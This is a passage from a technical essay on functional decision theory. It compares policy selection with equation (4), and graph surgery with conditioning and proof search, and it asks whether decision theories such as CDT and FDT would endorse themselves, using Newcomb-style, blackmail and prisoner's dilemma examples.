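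Jessica Taylor answered with a problem that has only one agent and a predictor. The agent is going to learn the value of O, a mathematical fact that is either 0 or 1, and to which it currently gives a 50% chance of being 1. It will then take action 0 or action 1. The predictor knows the agent's source code but not the value of O. It estimates p₀, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 0, and p₁, the probability that it takes action 1 if O is 1. The agent's utility depends only on these predictions:

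p₀ − 100(p₀ − p₁)²

The agent gains from a high p₀ but incurs a large penalty if p₀ and p₁ differ. Suppose first that it always gives a definite output and that the predictor is always right.

| Action if O = 0 | Action if O = 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −99 |
| 0 | 1 | −100 |

The policy version selects "always take action 1", which is worth 1. Under equation (4), an agent that has learned that O is 0 needs a probability q that it would take action 1 if O were 1. Its options are then worth

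- action 1: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−99) = 100q − 99
- action 0: q × (−100) + (1 − q) × 0 = −100q

so it takes action 1 only if q is above 49.5%. A similar calculation for an agent that has learned that O is 1 gives a threshold of 50%. An agent that gives its other output less than a 49.5% chance of being 1 therefore takes action 0 in either case, and ends up with 0 instead of 1.

The loss is small, but uncertainty can also lead to a much worse result. If the agent gives each output a 50% chance of being 1, it takes action 1 when it learns that O is 0, because −49 is slightly better than −50. When it learns that O is 1, it values both actions at −49.5. If it breaks the tie in favor of action 0, its two outputs differ and it gets −99.

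Equation (4) fails for different reasons in the two rooms and in Taylor's problem. In the two rooms, a person who expects to press A in both presses B, so her expectation was wrong. If she had known for certain what her function would return in the other room, she would have pressed the other button and won. In Taylor's problem, an agent that expects to take action 0 does take it. Better self-knowledge would not help this agent, because "always take action 0" is one of the inferior policies that no single change can improve.

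Taylor stated her problem in terms of probabilities and called it a continuous coordination problem. If the agent can choose p₀ and p₁ freely by randomizing, its utility is a smooth, concave function of them, so Radner's result applies. An agent that knows p₁ is 0 does best by setting p₀ to 0.005, which is worth 0.0025. The best p₀ is always 0.005 higher than p₁, up to the maximum of 1, and the best p₁ always equals p₀. The two are best responses to each other only when p₀ = p₁ = 1, which is also the best policy overall.

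An agent that can randomize and knows its other output therefore no longer gets stuck at 0, but one that is unsure of its outputs may still miss the best utility. If it expects each probability to be 0.2 on average, it sets p₀ to 0.205 and p₁ to 0.2, for a utility of 0.2025. This supports Taylor's claim that choosing a policy is guaranteed to solve the problem, while intervening on a graph is not.

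In the two rooms, randomization adds an inferior policy that no single change can improve, whereas in Taylor's problem it removes one. If each person presses A with a probability of one half, neither can do better by changing only her own probability, because she has an even chance of matching the other person whatever she does. This policy is worth $50 on average, half as much as "A if red, B if blue". Radner's result doesn't apply because the average payoff is shaped like a saddle, not a hill.

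### The weaker claim

Soares accepted Taylor's example. He wrote that he hadn't thought of putting such problems in terms of a predictor, and he agreed that "only matters in multi-agent dilemmas" was incorrect. He proposed the weaker claim that choosing policies matters only in problems that one can transform into multi-agent problems. He counted a problem as multi-agent if the winning strategy requires the agents to coordinate "logically-before" they make their observations. His own test was to ask whether all the instances of himself in a problem need to get together beforehand, or whether each can improvise after seeing its observation.

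The two-room problem passes this test without any transformation. Neither person can tell from the color of her room which button to press, so they need a plan that assigns a button to each color. The same commenter who had criticized the footnote offered two variants with one person. In one, the person wakes with amnesia on two consecutive days in rooms of different colors, and wins $100 by pressing different buttons on the two days. In the other, a predictor works out which button the person would press in a room of the other color, and pays if it differs from the one actually pressed. The plan "A if red, B if blue" wins in all three versions, and the commenter holds that coordination, amnesia and prediction all produce the same set of problems.

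In Taylor's problem, we can treat the agent that learns O is 0 and the agent that learns O is 1 as two people with a shared payoff. Each should take the same action as the other, at least when their outputs are definite. They need to settle on action 1 together, so the weaker claim holds here too.

But we can transform any problem in this way by treating each possible observation as a separate team member, so the claim tells us little unless it also says when the members need to coordinate. They don't need to if, for each observation, one action is better than the others whatever the remaining outputs are. Suppose this condition holds and there are finitely many observations. We can then start from any policy and replace its outputs one at a time with the best action for each observation. No replacement lowers the expected utility, and we always end at the same policy, so that policy is the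 best. Equation (4) also finds it, whatever the agent believes about its other outputs, because the best action for each observation doesn't depend on them.

The transparent boxes satisfy this condition, but the two rooms and Taylor's problem do not, because the best output for one observation changes with the output for the other. Stated this way, Soares's weaker claim is correct: the policy version can improve on equation (4) only if the best response to some observation depends on the agent's responses to others.

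Equation (4) sets one output node at a time, regardless of the number of agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the two agents have the same information and therefore share one output node, so the equation sets the output for both at once. Taylor's problem has one agent but two output nodes, so the equation cannot set both together.

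## Building the hypothetical by graph surgery, conditioning or proof

Equation (4) and the policy version both require an agent to work out what would follow if its function returned something it does not actually return. In the examples so far, a ready-made graph has determined these consequences. An agent without such a graph needs another way to work out what follows from "my function returns a".

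Researchers have tried building the hypothetical by graph surgery, conditioning and proof, and these methods can give very different answers. For example, suppose that one digit far out in π and one far out in e are both 9, so their sum is 18, and someone asks what the digits would be if the sum were 17.

- Surgery on a graph: the sum depends on the digits and not the other way round, so setting the sum to 17 leaves the digits as they were.
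- Conditioning: a person who has not computed the digits, and supposes that their sum is 17, concludes that one is 8 and the other 9.
- Proof: "the sum is 17" contradicts arithmetic, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that both digits are 0.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from a more general idea. They imagine an operator, true(φ), that takes a logical sentence φ and changes the distribution P to represent a scenario in which φ is true. For example, P(Riemann | true(¬TPC)) would be the agent's probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. The decision rule would then be

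FDT*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a))

This rule needs no graph because the operator would determine what depends on what, but nobody knows how to define the operator. MacAskill argues that an obvious definition, based on the closest world where φ is true, would give useless answers. In the closest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, either mathematics as a whole is different or every statement is true. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he pictures a world without atoms or electrons, which wouldn't help an agent choose between boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to need much less than a general operator, since their agent only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output.

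### Surgery on a given graph

Equation (4) replaces the `true` operator with Pearl's `do` operator and takes the graph as an input. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same method for whole policies.

The hard part is drawing the graph, and a single arrow can change the agent's choice. In one of their examples, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The right graph has arrows to the opponent's action from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. The expected value of cooperating is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and that of defecting is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Without the arrow from the algorithm, the agent would defect, as a CDT agent does.

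A search for exact copies of the agent would miss this opponent. It might also miss a true copy whose code is in another programming language or is deliberately obscure. If the agent starts from an accurate model of the world as a collection of molecules, it has to find the algorithms among the molecules before it can draw arrows between those algorithms.

Demski doubts that CDT is much better off. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself. Their choices always match, so he thinks the robot would more easily learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers. Standard methods for learning causal graphs might therefore produce some of FDT's arrows, but Demski adds that they would do so by accident, so the arrows might not be the right ones.

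### What a logical arrow could mean

*Operationalizing FDT* proposes to define arrows between logical facts from patterns of dependence, as statisticians do when they infer causal arrows. For example, to someone who has computed neither digit, the digit of π carries no information about the digit of e. But once she learns that their sum is 18, she can infer either digit from the other. By the usual rules for causal graphs, if two facts are independent but become dependent given a third, both have arrows to the third. The arrows therefore run from the digits to the sum.

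The post suggests three ways to find such patterns. An agent that cannot compute everything needs probabilities for logical facts anyway, so it could look for dependence in its own model of the world. But an agent that has already computed both digits gives their values probability 1, so it has no dependence left to find. It would have to forget the digits or return to an earlier state of belief.

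A logical inductor would make "earlier state" precise. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them step by step as it computes more, so the agent could go back to a step before it knew the digits.

The third suggestion treats two facts as dependent if an argument for one makes it easier to write an argument for the other. This can be true even when the agent knows both facts, so the suggestion avoids artificial ignorance. The post's author would still want to check that the resulting graphs match intuition.

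Dependence alone does not always determine an arrow's direction. With only two variables, an arrow from A to B can fit the same probabilities as an arrow from B to A, but setting A changes B only in the first case. The post relies on real graphs having enough other variables to determine the direction. FDT needs the correct direction because an agent that drew the arrow from the prediction to its own output would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

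### Conditioning on the function's output

In footnote 9 of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an alternative that some functional decision theorists hope for, which they call an evidential version of FDT:

FDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | FDT(P̲, x̲) = a)

The agent conditions its distribution on the sentence "my function returns a" and calculates the expected utility. Unlike an EDT agent, it conditions on its function's output rather than its physical act, and it does not condition on its observation.

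Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so if the function returns a₁, the sentence "my function returns a₂" has probability 0, and conditioning on it means dividing by zero. The agent therefore needs a distribution that represents uncertainty about logic, like that of a person who has read a program's code but has not yet worked out what it returns. Demski considers logical inductors major progress toward such distributions, but he says that so far they have only produced a kind of logically uncertain EDT, which resembles FDT in some problems and not in others.

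Conditioning can mislead an agent even when the probability is nonzero. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck it. When it conditions on taking the best action, it infers that it has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. Conditioning on the function's output avoids this mistake, because the rays change the machine's behavior without changing what the function returns. But an agent that is nearly sure of its output could make a similar mistake by treating a different output as evidence that it has misread its own code.

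Wei Dai favors conditioning, according to comments by Soares that Bensinger relayed to the 2018 LessWrong discussion. Soares remembers Dai waiting for an account in which reasoning about impossible outputs would follow from conditioning a logically uncertain distribution, without causal-style graphs. That would suit Dai's own theory, whose "mathematical intuition" already assigns probabilities to the ways programs might run. Soares recalls that this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to coauthor the FDT paper. Soares disagrees with Dai, and the paper emphasizes graphs, but he says he tried to make its formalization general enough to allow conditioning.

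The paper gives a reason for preferring surgery. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we might suspect that she had a good reason, such as a nearby stranger buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer. Surgery removes the suspicion because it cuts the arrows from an agent's reasons to her choice.

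### When outputs share a source

Cutting those arrows can also remove a connection that benefits the agent. In the coin game from the previous section, the agent sees one side of a coin and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have chosen the same amount on seeing the other side. Suppose the agent's general way of thinking determines both outputs. If it is bold, the agent chooses $20 on both sides, and if it is cautious, $10 on both. The agent assigns a probability of 25% to being bold.

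The agent sees heads. If it sets Output(heads) by surgery, it cuts the arrow from the source, so the chance that Output(tails) is $20 stays at 25% and it chooses $10, as before. If it conditions instead, an output of $20 on heads means its thinking is bold and its output on tails is also $20. Choosing $20 is then worth $20, and choosing $10 is worth $10.

The policy version gets the $20 by either method because it fixes both outputs at once. The methods differ again when the policies of two agents have a common source, as they may in the dilemma of the guard and the inmate.

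Conditioning does worse in a logical form of XOR blackmail from *Operationalizing FDT*. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on its death. Given the proof, an agent that conditions on burning the money infers that it will live, so it burns the money. Under surgery, burning the money leaves the chance of death unchanged and costs $10. But this hypothetical includes cases in which the agent both burns the money and dies, which the proof rules out, so an agent that uses surgery must also set the proof aside.

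Setting such knowledge aside is a separate step from cutting arrows. The post arranges the two steps in a two-by-two table, shown here with the results for Parfit's hitchhiker and the coin game with a common source:

| | Keep observed values downstream of the output | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut the arrows into the output node** | Does not pay the driver; chooses $10 | A logical version of CDT: pays the driver; chooses $10 |
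| **Leave those arrows in place** | EDT: does not pay the driver; chooses $20 | EDT with forgetting: pays the driver; chooses $20 |

The results for the driver come from the post, and those for the coin game follow from the calculation above. The post's author is unsure which of the two options on the right is better. The lower one does best in these two problems, but it keeps every connection that runs through the source, even those the agent can't use. If bold thinkers also tended to have a certain illness, an agent following this option would count choosing $10 as good news about its health.

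### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also define a method that uses neither a graph nor probabilities. It treats the environment as a program E(), which returns an outcome, and the agent as a program A(), which returns a policy. Given a finite list of outcomes and a finite set of policies, it works as follows:

1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. For each policy π, check whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, proves "if A() = π, then E() = this outcome".
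3. Return the first policy for which there is a proof. If there is none, go on to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If the list runs out, return the first policy in alphabetical order.

Their example resembles mechanical blackmail. A researcher who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and does so only if the code shows that the agent would pay. The possible outcomes, in millions, are 0, −100 and −150. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher's copy of the agent would refuse too, so the method returns "refuse". Nobody has to point out the copy beforehand, since any proof about E() has to take account of it. (No ordinary computer could carry out the method, because no program can always tell whether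 a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein mean it as a definition of the best policy.)

Its weakness is the phrase "if A() = π". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. For example, a program might always return Low in an environment where High leads to an outcome of 3, Med to 2 and Low to 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the search reaches Med before High, it returns Med as the best policy.

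The method avoids this error when it evaluates itself. If it returned Med because of a proof that it does not return Med, Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. They are still uneasy about asking what would happen if a program that always returns Low "chose" High, and they wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

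The method also needs a proof of a definite outcome, which may not exist if the outcome depends partly on chance or if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent. To maximize expected utility instead, the agent would have to condition on A() = π, which brings back the division by zero.

A proof-based agent can do badly against a weaker opponent even when it has all the proofs it needs. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human playing against the agent knows that it can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, finds that it can get at most $1, and writes 1.

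Writing the environment as a program that takes the policy as an input, Env(π), avoids supposing anything false. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, this program would call π twice, once for each prisoner. The agent can then run it with every policy and choose the best, because Env(π) has a value even for policies the agent will not adopt. But the programmer, by writing the second call, has already decided that the twin's choice depends on the agent's, whereas in the proof-based version this dependence has to be found by proof search.

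### Whether two processes compute the same function

Drawing an arrow or writing a second call to π assumes that some physical process computes the agent's function. MacAskill argues that there is no fact about which function a process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not, and omits it whenever an ordinary one would display it. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result, but if it means "positive", the calculator does what an ordinary one does. The physical process is the same either way, so which function the calculator computes depends on how people read the display.

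Whether a predictor's simulation computes the agent's function would likewise depend on how we interpret it. The agent should take one box if the simulation computes that function and both boxes if it doesn't. MacAskill also warns of unwanted matches. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

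A recent variant called pragmatic FDT treats labels as arbitrary and counts two functions as equivalent if they are the same up to relabelling. This means that their inputs can be paired one to one, and their outputs one to one, so that paired inputs always give paired outputs. The two calculators are equivalent in this sense because their outputs differ only by a minus sign.

An agent following this variant starts with the act CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that are probably equivalent to its own function, and departs from CDT only if it expects to gain. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem it would otherwise expect box B to be empty, so that taking both boxes is worth $1,000. If it assigns probability r to the predictor's simulation matching its own function, taking one box is worth r × $1,000,000, so it takes one box if r is above 0.1%. It ignores the economy because nobody has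 found a usable match there.

Relabelling deals with the minus sign, but it is too permissive to identify a predictor. If an agent is going to take one box and a lamp in the room is on, one can match "one box" with "on" and "two boxes" with "off". Unlike a simulation, the lamp would still be on if the agent's function returned "two boxes". Pragmatic FDT therefore also relies on tests, such as running both processes on many inputs, looking for one where they disagree, and checking a predictor's record in randomized trials. Programmers use similar tests to judge whether two programs do the same job, so these tests leave much less room for arbitrary readings than MacAskill suggests. But they test how a process would respond to a different output, so the agent still needs a way to reason about outputs that its function does not return.

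Some predictors do not compute anything like the agent's function. MacAskill imagines one that predicts from nationality, knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Pragmatic FDT recommends taking both boxes here, since the agent's output has no effect on its nationality. MacAskill argues that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski suggests that the agent's decision could still have a weaker connection to the prediction. If a tenth of Scots decide as they do because of a fairy tale that the agent also grew up with, those Scots might have decided differently if the agent had, but they may be too few to change the prediction.

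### How finely to divide observations

Inputs raise the same difficulty as outputs. Because x is part of an output node's name, two copies of an agent share a node only if they have the same x. Suppose that in the twin prisoner's dilemma, only one twin's room has a clock. If x includes everything the twins see, they have separate output nodes. Unless someone draws an arrow between the nodes, each twin holds the other's choice fixed and defects for the extra $1,000. If x includes only the rules of the dilemma, they share a node and both cooperate.

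Leaving details out of x does not always help. In the two-room problem, only the color of the room distinguishes the two people. If x omits the color, both people share an output node, press the same button and get nothing.

The policy version works better here, because dividing observations more finely adds policies without removing any. If each twin was equally likely to get either room, "cooperate with or without a clock" has an expected value of $1,000,000 under the prior, while "defect only if there is a clock" has one of $500,500. The twins therefore cooperate even if x includes the clock.

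But the name of the node also includes P and G. Under a literal reading, two agents whose priors differ slightly on some irrelevant matter run the function on different inputs, and choosing a policy over observations does not connect them. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the naming rule this strictly in one of their models, where an agent who does not know whether she likes smoking has a separate output node for each possibility, with no arrow between the two.

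Pragmatic FDT groups inputs by their relevance to the decision. Every way of typing "2 + 2 =" counts as the same input to a calculator, and the twins only need to know that they will both cooperate or both defect. This works when someone can say in advance which differences are relevant. The color of a room is usually irrelevant, but in the two-room problem it matters because the agents can use it to coordinate. Soares and Fallenstein leave open what counts as an observation and which actions are available to the agent.

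No method can yet determine, from a detailed description of the world alone, what would change if the agent's function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call learning these dependences from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can solve it. One commenter on their paper thinks no single rule could work for every agent, because what counts as changing or responding depends on the question someone is asking. Soares and Fallenstein doubt whether it even makes sense to ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something else.

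## Whether each version would choose itself

An agent that can build hypotheticals can use them to compare decision theories as well as acts. Suppose an agent may choose, before a problem begins, which theory it will follow. A theory endorses itself if an agent that follows it would choose that same theory. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to pass this test, and they count CDT's failure against it.

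Self-endorsement is easy to confuse with dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plans one makes, and with never paying to avoid information. In the transparent boxes, a CDT agent choosing a plan before the prediction would plan to leave the $1,000 behind, but it takes the money when it sees the full box, so it is not dynamically consistent. However, it would not pay to avoid seeing the boxes, because it would take both without looking too.

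The coin game separates the properties in another way. In this game, an agent gets the $10 or $20 it chooses only if it would choose the same amount on seeing either side of the coin. An agent that follows equation (4) and is sure it would choose $10 on the other side will choose $10. If it could plan beforehand, it would plan to choose $20 on both sides, and it would carry out this plan if it expected its other output to follow the plan too. It can therefore be dynamically consistent, but it would not choose equation (4) as its rule, because without a plan it would get only $10 by following the equation. It would also pay up to $10 for a blindfold, because an agent that can't see the coin has only one output to set and sets it to $20.

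### The arguments from precommitment and information

Yudkowsky and Soares use two of these properties to argue for one-boxing when the transparent box is full. In their argument from precommitment, they note that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-box if they had advance notice. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. An FDT agent gets the same benefit without doing anything in advance, so it avoids the foresight and possible expense that binding oneself involves.

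Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument relies on the common economic principle that a rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. An EDT agent that will see inside the boxes expects $11,000, since it will take both whatever it sees. With a blindfold, it would take only box B and expect $990,000, if the predictor treats blindfolded one-boxers like any others. So it would pay up to $979,000 not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because they think of information as a tool that an agent can ignore when it isn't useful.

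An agent using the policy version can always disregard a piece of information by adopting the policy of doing what it would have done without it. Its best policy with the information is therefore at least as good as its best policy without it, provided that nobody reacts to the fact that the agent is informed. If a predictor left box B empty for anyone who looked, an FDT agent would want a blindfold too. The coin game shows that an agent following the equation Yudkowsky and Soares print can assign negative value to information. Their claim that functional decision theorists never do so is true only of the version they prefer.

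A causal decision theorist can deny that leaving the $1,000 is rational just because binding oneself to leave it would be. Binding oneself before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box, but leaving the $1,000 afterwards only loses that money. Simon Burgess accepts the resulting inconsistency over time as rational, as did James Joyce in conversation with Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory endorses. This reply states the disagreement but gives Burgess and Joyce no reason to change their minds.

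The philosopher Arif Ahmed tries to supply such a reason with a principle about sequences of choices, which *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses. Many people accept that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for a single act also supports it for a series of choices, and he describes a form of Newcomb's problem in which a CDT agent violates the principle for a series. Something similar happens when a CDT agent pays $10 to bind itself and then takes one box. It knows that declining the offer and taking one box anyway would have left it $10 richer, but it pays because it doesn't trust itself to take one box later.

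Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to utility. They write that they would plausibly endorse binding or blindfolding if agents needed those practices to do well. They object to a theory that recommends a blindfold because its followers end up with less utility than they could have had.

### Why CDT would replace itself only for the future

One might hope that a CDT agent would correct its own theory if it could rewrite its code. Soares and Fallenstein show that it would do so only in part. Their example has four steps:

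1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

At step 1, a CDT agent calculates that rewriting itself to cooperate with its copy will cause both players to cooperate, so it rewrites itself. If it hasn't done so by step 3, it won't do so then, because each copy now holds the other's decision fixed and calculates that committing to cooperate can only lower its own payoff. The agent has the same preferences at both steps, but at step 3 it builds its causal hypotheticals from a later point, when its decision no longer causes the other copy's.

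The agent that CDT would choose to become is called Son of CDT. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at 7:00. One predictor scanned it at 6:59 and correctly predicted what it would do at 7:00, and another will scan it at 8:00. Rewriting affects the second scan but not the first, so the agent designs its successor to take one box from the second predictor and both boxes from the first. The successor would take both boxes from the first predictor even if that predictor waited until 9:00 to fill its box, because the prediction would still be based on the 6:59 scan, which the rewrite cannot affect.

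This can be expensive, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. After she obtains the code, but before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. If the agent would do this, she could work that out from the code and would not release the virus.

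A CDT agent declines to rewrite itself. It believes that changing its code now can't affect the researcher's prediction, which was based on its original code. If it is sure that she has predicted payment, it expects the virus to arrive either way, costing it $150 million if it has rewritten itself and $100 million if it hasn't. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to prevent the change. Son of CDT would make the same choice if the researcher's copy dated from before its creation.

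Choosing policies isn't enough to solve this problem. Soares and Fallenstein consider a variant of CDT that chooses a policy without updating but still uses causal hypotheticals. This variant refuses ordinary blackmail but gives in to retro blackmail. To refuse both, an agent must also recognize that the researcher's copy of it will make the same decision about rewriting.

An agent that follows Son of CDT would not replace its theory, since it keeps using the causal hypotheticals from the moment it was created. So an agent can endorse its own theory and still pay retro blackmailers. A simpler case is the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares call alphabetical decision theory, which says to take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent that follows this rule would choose it over causal, evidential and functional decision theory. Self-endorsement is therefore little evidence that a theory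 is right, though a lack of it may count against the theory.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, meaning that an FDT agent would not want to replace its theory. Their example is Fiona, an FDT agent in the mechanical blackmail problem. Even after the letter arrives, she doesn't want to switch to CDT for just long enough to pay. If her function switched to CDT whenever a letter arrived, it would be a function that pays, and the blackmailer would have predicted this. In the hypothetical she considers, the switch therefore leads to more blackmail.

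A decision problem is fair, in the sense used here, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor cares only about whether the agent takes one box, not about its reasons. A problem in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT is unfair, and so is one in which a mind reader rewards people now for what they would do in some other problem. An FDT agent that expected to meet the mind reader who rewards EDT would have good reason to become an EDT agent. No theory does best in every unfair problem, since one can always invent a problem that rewards agents for using a different theory.

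The definition is informal, and Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of why it is hard to make exact. In the example, someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet Fiona always loses, while Carl, a CDT agent, might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think one should compare her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they know of no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

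A stricter condition requires a single function W to give the expected utility of each policy, whoever adopts it. The game with Fiona's copy is then unfair, because Carl can win by taking the action that the copy doesn't take, but Fiona can't win with any action. A game tree like the one Demski draws for Bomb automatically satisfies the condition, because its payoffs depend only on the moves.

### When the policy version endorses itself

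Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents FDT directly as a theory for choosing policies. In its formula, the agent first finds the best policy, then uses its observations only to look up an action in that policy. An agent that keeps the same prior therefore finds the same policy before and after an observation and follows it, which makes the agent dynamically consistent.

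The argument that it also endorses itself is short. W(π) is again the expected utility of policy π under the prior. Let π_T be the policy that an agent would end up following if it adopted theory T. The policy version produces a policy π* that is at least as good as every other policy, so for any theory T,

W(π*) ≥ W(π_T)

An agent choosing beforehand by the same W can therefore do no better than to choose the policy version, although another theory may tie with it. (If there is no best policy, as can happen with infinitely many observations, the argument does not apply.) The conclusion depends on three conditions:

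- **The same prior.** The agent must judge the theories by the same probabilities that the policy version will use. If it already knows that Omega's coin has landed tails, it will not choose a theory that pays $100 because of what would have happened on heads.
- **The same set of policies.** Suppose a predictor pays $100 for any choice it fails to foresee, and the agent can follow only definite policies, all of which the predictor foresees. The agent would gladly hand over to a successor that could toss a truly random coin and win half the time.
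- **Payoffs that depend only on behavior.** Otherwise W(π_T) does not capture everything the agent gets from adopting T. The mind reader who rewards EDT agents breaks this condition.

The same argument applies to an agent that follows equation (4). Before it has observed anything, choosing a theory to follow is an ordinary choice of action, and the agent scores each theory by the policy that results. So it would choose the policy version or a theory that does equally well. It can keep equation (4) in the transparent boxes, where the equation finds the best policy anyway, but in the two-room problem and Taylor's it can do so only if its expectations about itself happen to be favorable.

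MacDermott and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using causal graphs that include an agent's decision rule. They find that to act as it would ideally have bound itself to act, an agent must select a decision rule instead of a single decision and must stop conditioning on what it observes. Equation (4) doesn't condition on observations, but it selects only one of the rule's outputs instead of the whole rule.

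### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* tries to show with an example that equation (4) fails this test. Someone copies a deterministic agent and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. A random process makes one of them the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns its own role, and they cannot communicate. The payoffs are as follows, with the inmate's first:

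| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would get in the corresponding position. Each player gains 2 or 4 by defecting, whatever the other does.

Since the copies have observed different things, they have separate output nodes, Output(guard) and Output(inmate). Neither is downstream of the other, because a function can return "cooperate" for one role and "defect" for the other. The post argues that an agent in the guard's role will therefore treat the inmate's action as independent of its own and defect. The inmate will do the same, and they will get 0 and −1 instead of the 4 and 3 they would have got if both had cooperated. An agent that knew it would face this game would not choose to follow such a theory.

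The post also considers a common source, a computation C with arrows to both output nodes. As in the coin game with a common source, surgery cuts the arrow from C, so an agent using equation (4) can't make use of the common source, but an agent that conditioned on its output could. If the copies choose alike with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes, cooperating is worth 8r − 4 to the guard and defecting is worth 6 − 6r. The guard should then cooperate if r is above 5/7 (about 71%), and the inmate's threshold is the same.

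The argument for defection depends on what the agent counts as its utility. If it counts only the payoff for the role it has learned it is in, defecting is better whatever the other copy does. But the post assumes that FDT is updateless, and an updateless agent doesn't condition on its role. Under the prior, it has an even chance of being the guard or the inmate, so it should average its payoff over both.

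The post does not calculate this average, but it follows from equation (4). Suppose the agent has learned that it is the guard and considers setting Output(guard) to "defect", while Output(inmate) is "cooperate". In half the cases it is the guard and gets 6. In the other half it is the inmate and its copy is the guard. The copy runs the same function, so it defects and the agent gets −5, which makes the average 0.5. The other combinations work the same way, and the figures are the same if the agent has learned that it is the inmate.

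| Output for the other role | Cooperate in the role learned | Defect in the role learned |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| defect | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Cooperating is better in both rows, so an agent that follows equation (4) cooperates whatever it expects its other output to be. It does so even though the two nodes have no arrow between them and no common source. Its output as the guard matters in both halves of the calculation because the same output controls its copy when the roles are reversed.

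Cooperating remains better in every case even if the odds aren't exactly even, as long as the chance of being the guard is between 40% and 60%. If that chance is between 60% and 80%, cooperating in both roles is still the best policy, but an agent that has learned it is the guard will cooperate only if it thinks it likely enough that it would cooperate as the inmate.

Switching to the policy version, as the post recommends, does not change what the agents do in the original dilemma. If utility is the average over both roles, they cooperate under either version. If utility is only the payoff of the role the agent has learned it has, they defect under either version. Under the policy version, the guard prefers the policy "defect as the guard, cooperate as the inmate", which gives the guard 6. The inmate prefers the reverse, which gives the inmate 5. Each carries out its own half of the policy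 it prefers, so both defect.

In that second case, the agent wants a good average before it learns its role, and afterwards it wants the best result for the guard or for the inmate. No theory can be expected to endorse itself when the agent's goal changes like this, whether the theory chooses actions or policies. The post is right that equation (4) does not always endorse itself, but the evidence for this comes from problems like the two rooms, where each output should depend on the other.

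### Which moment's prior counts

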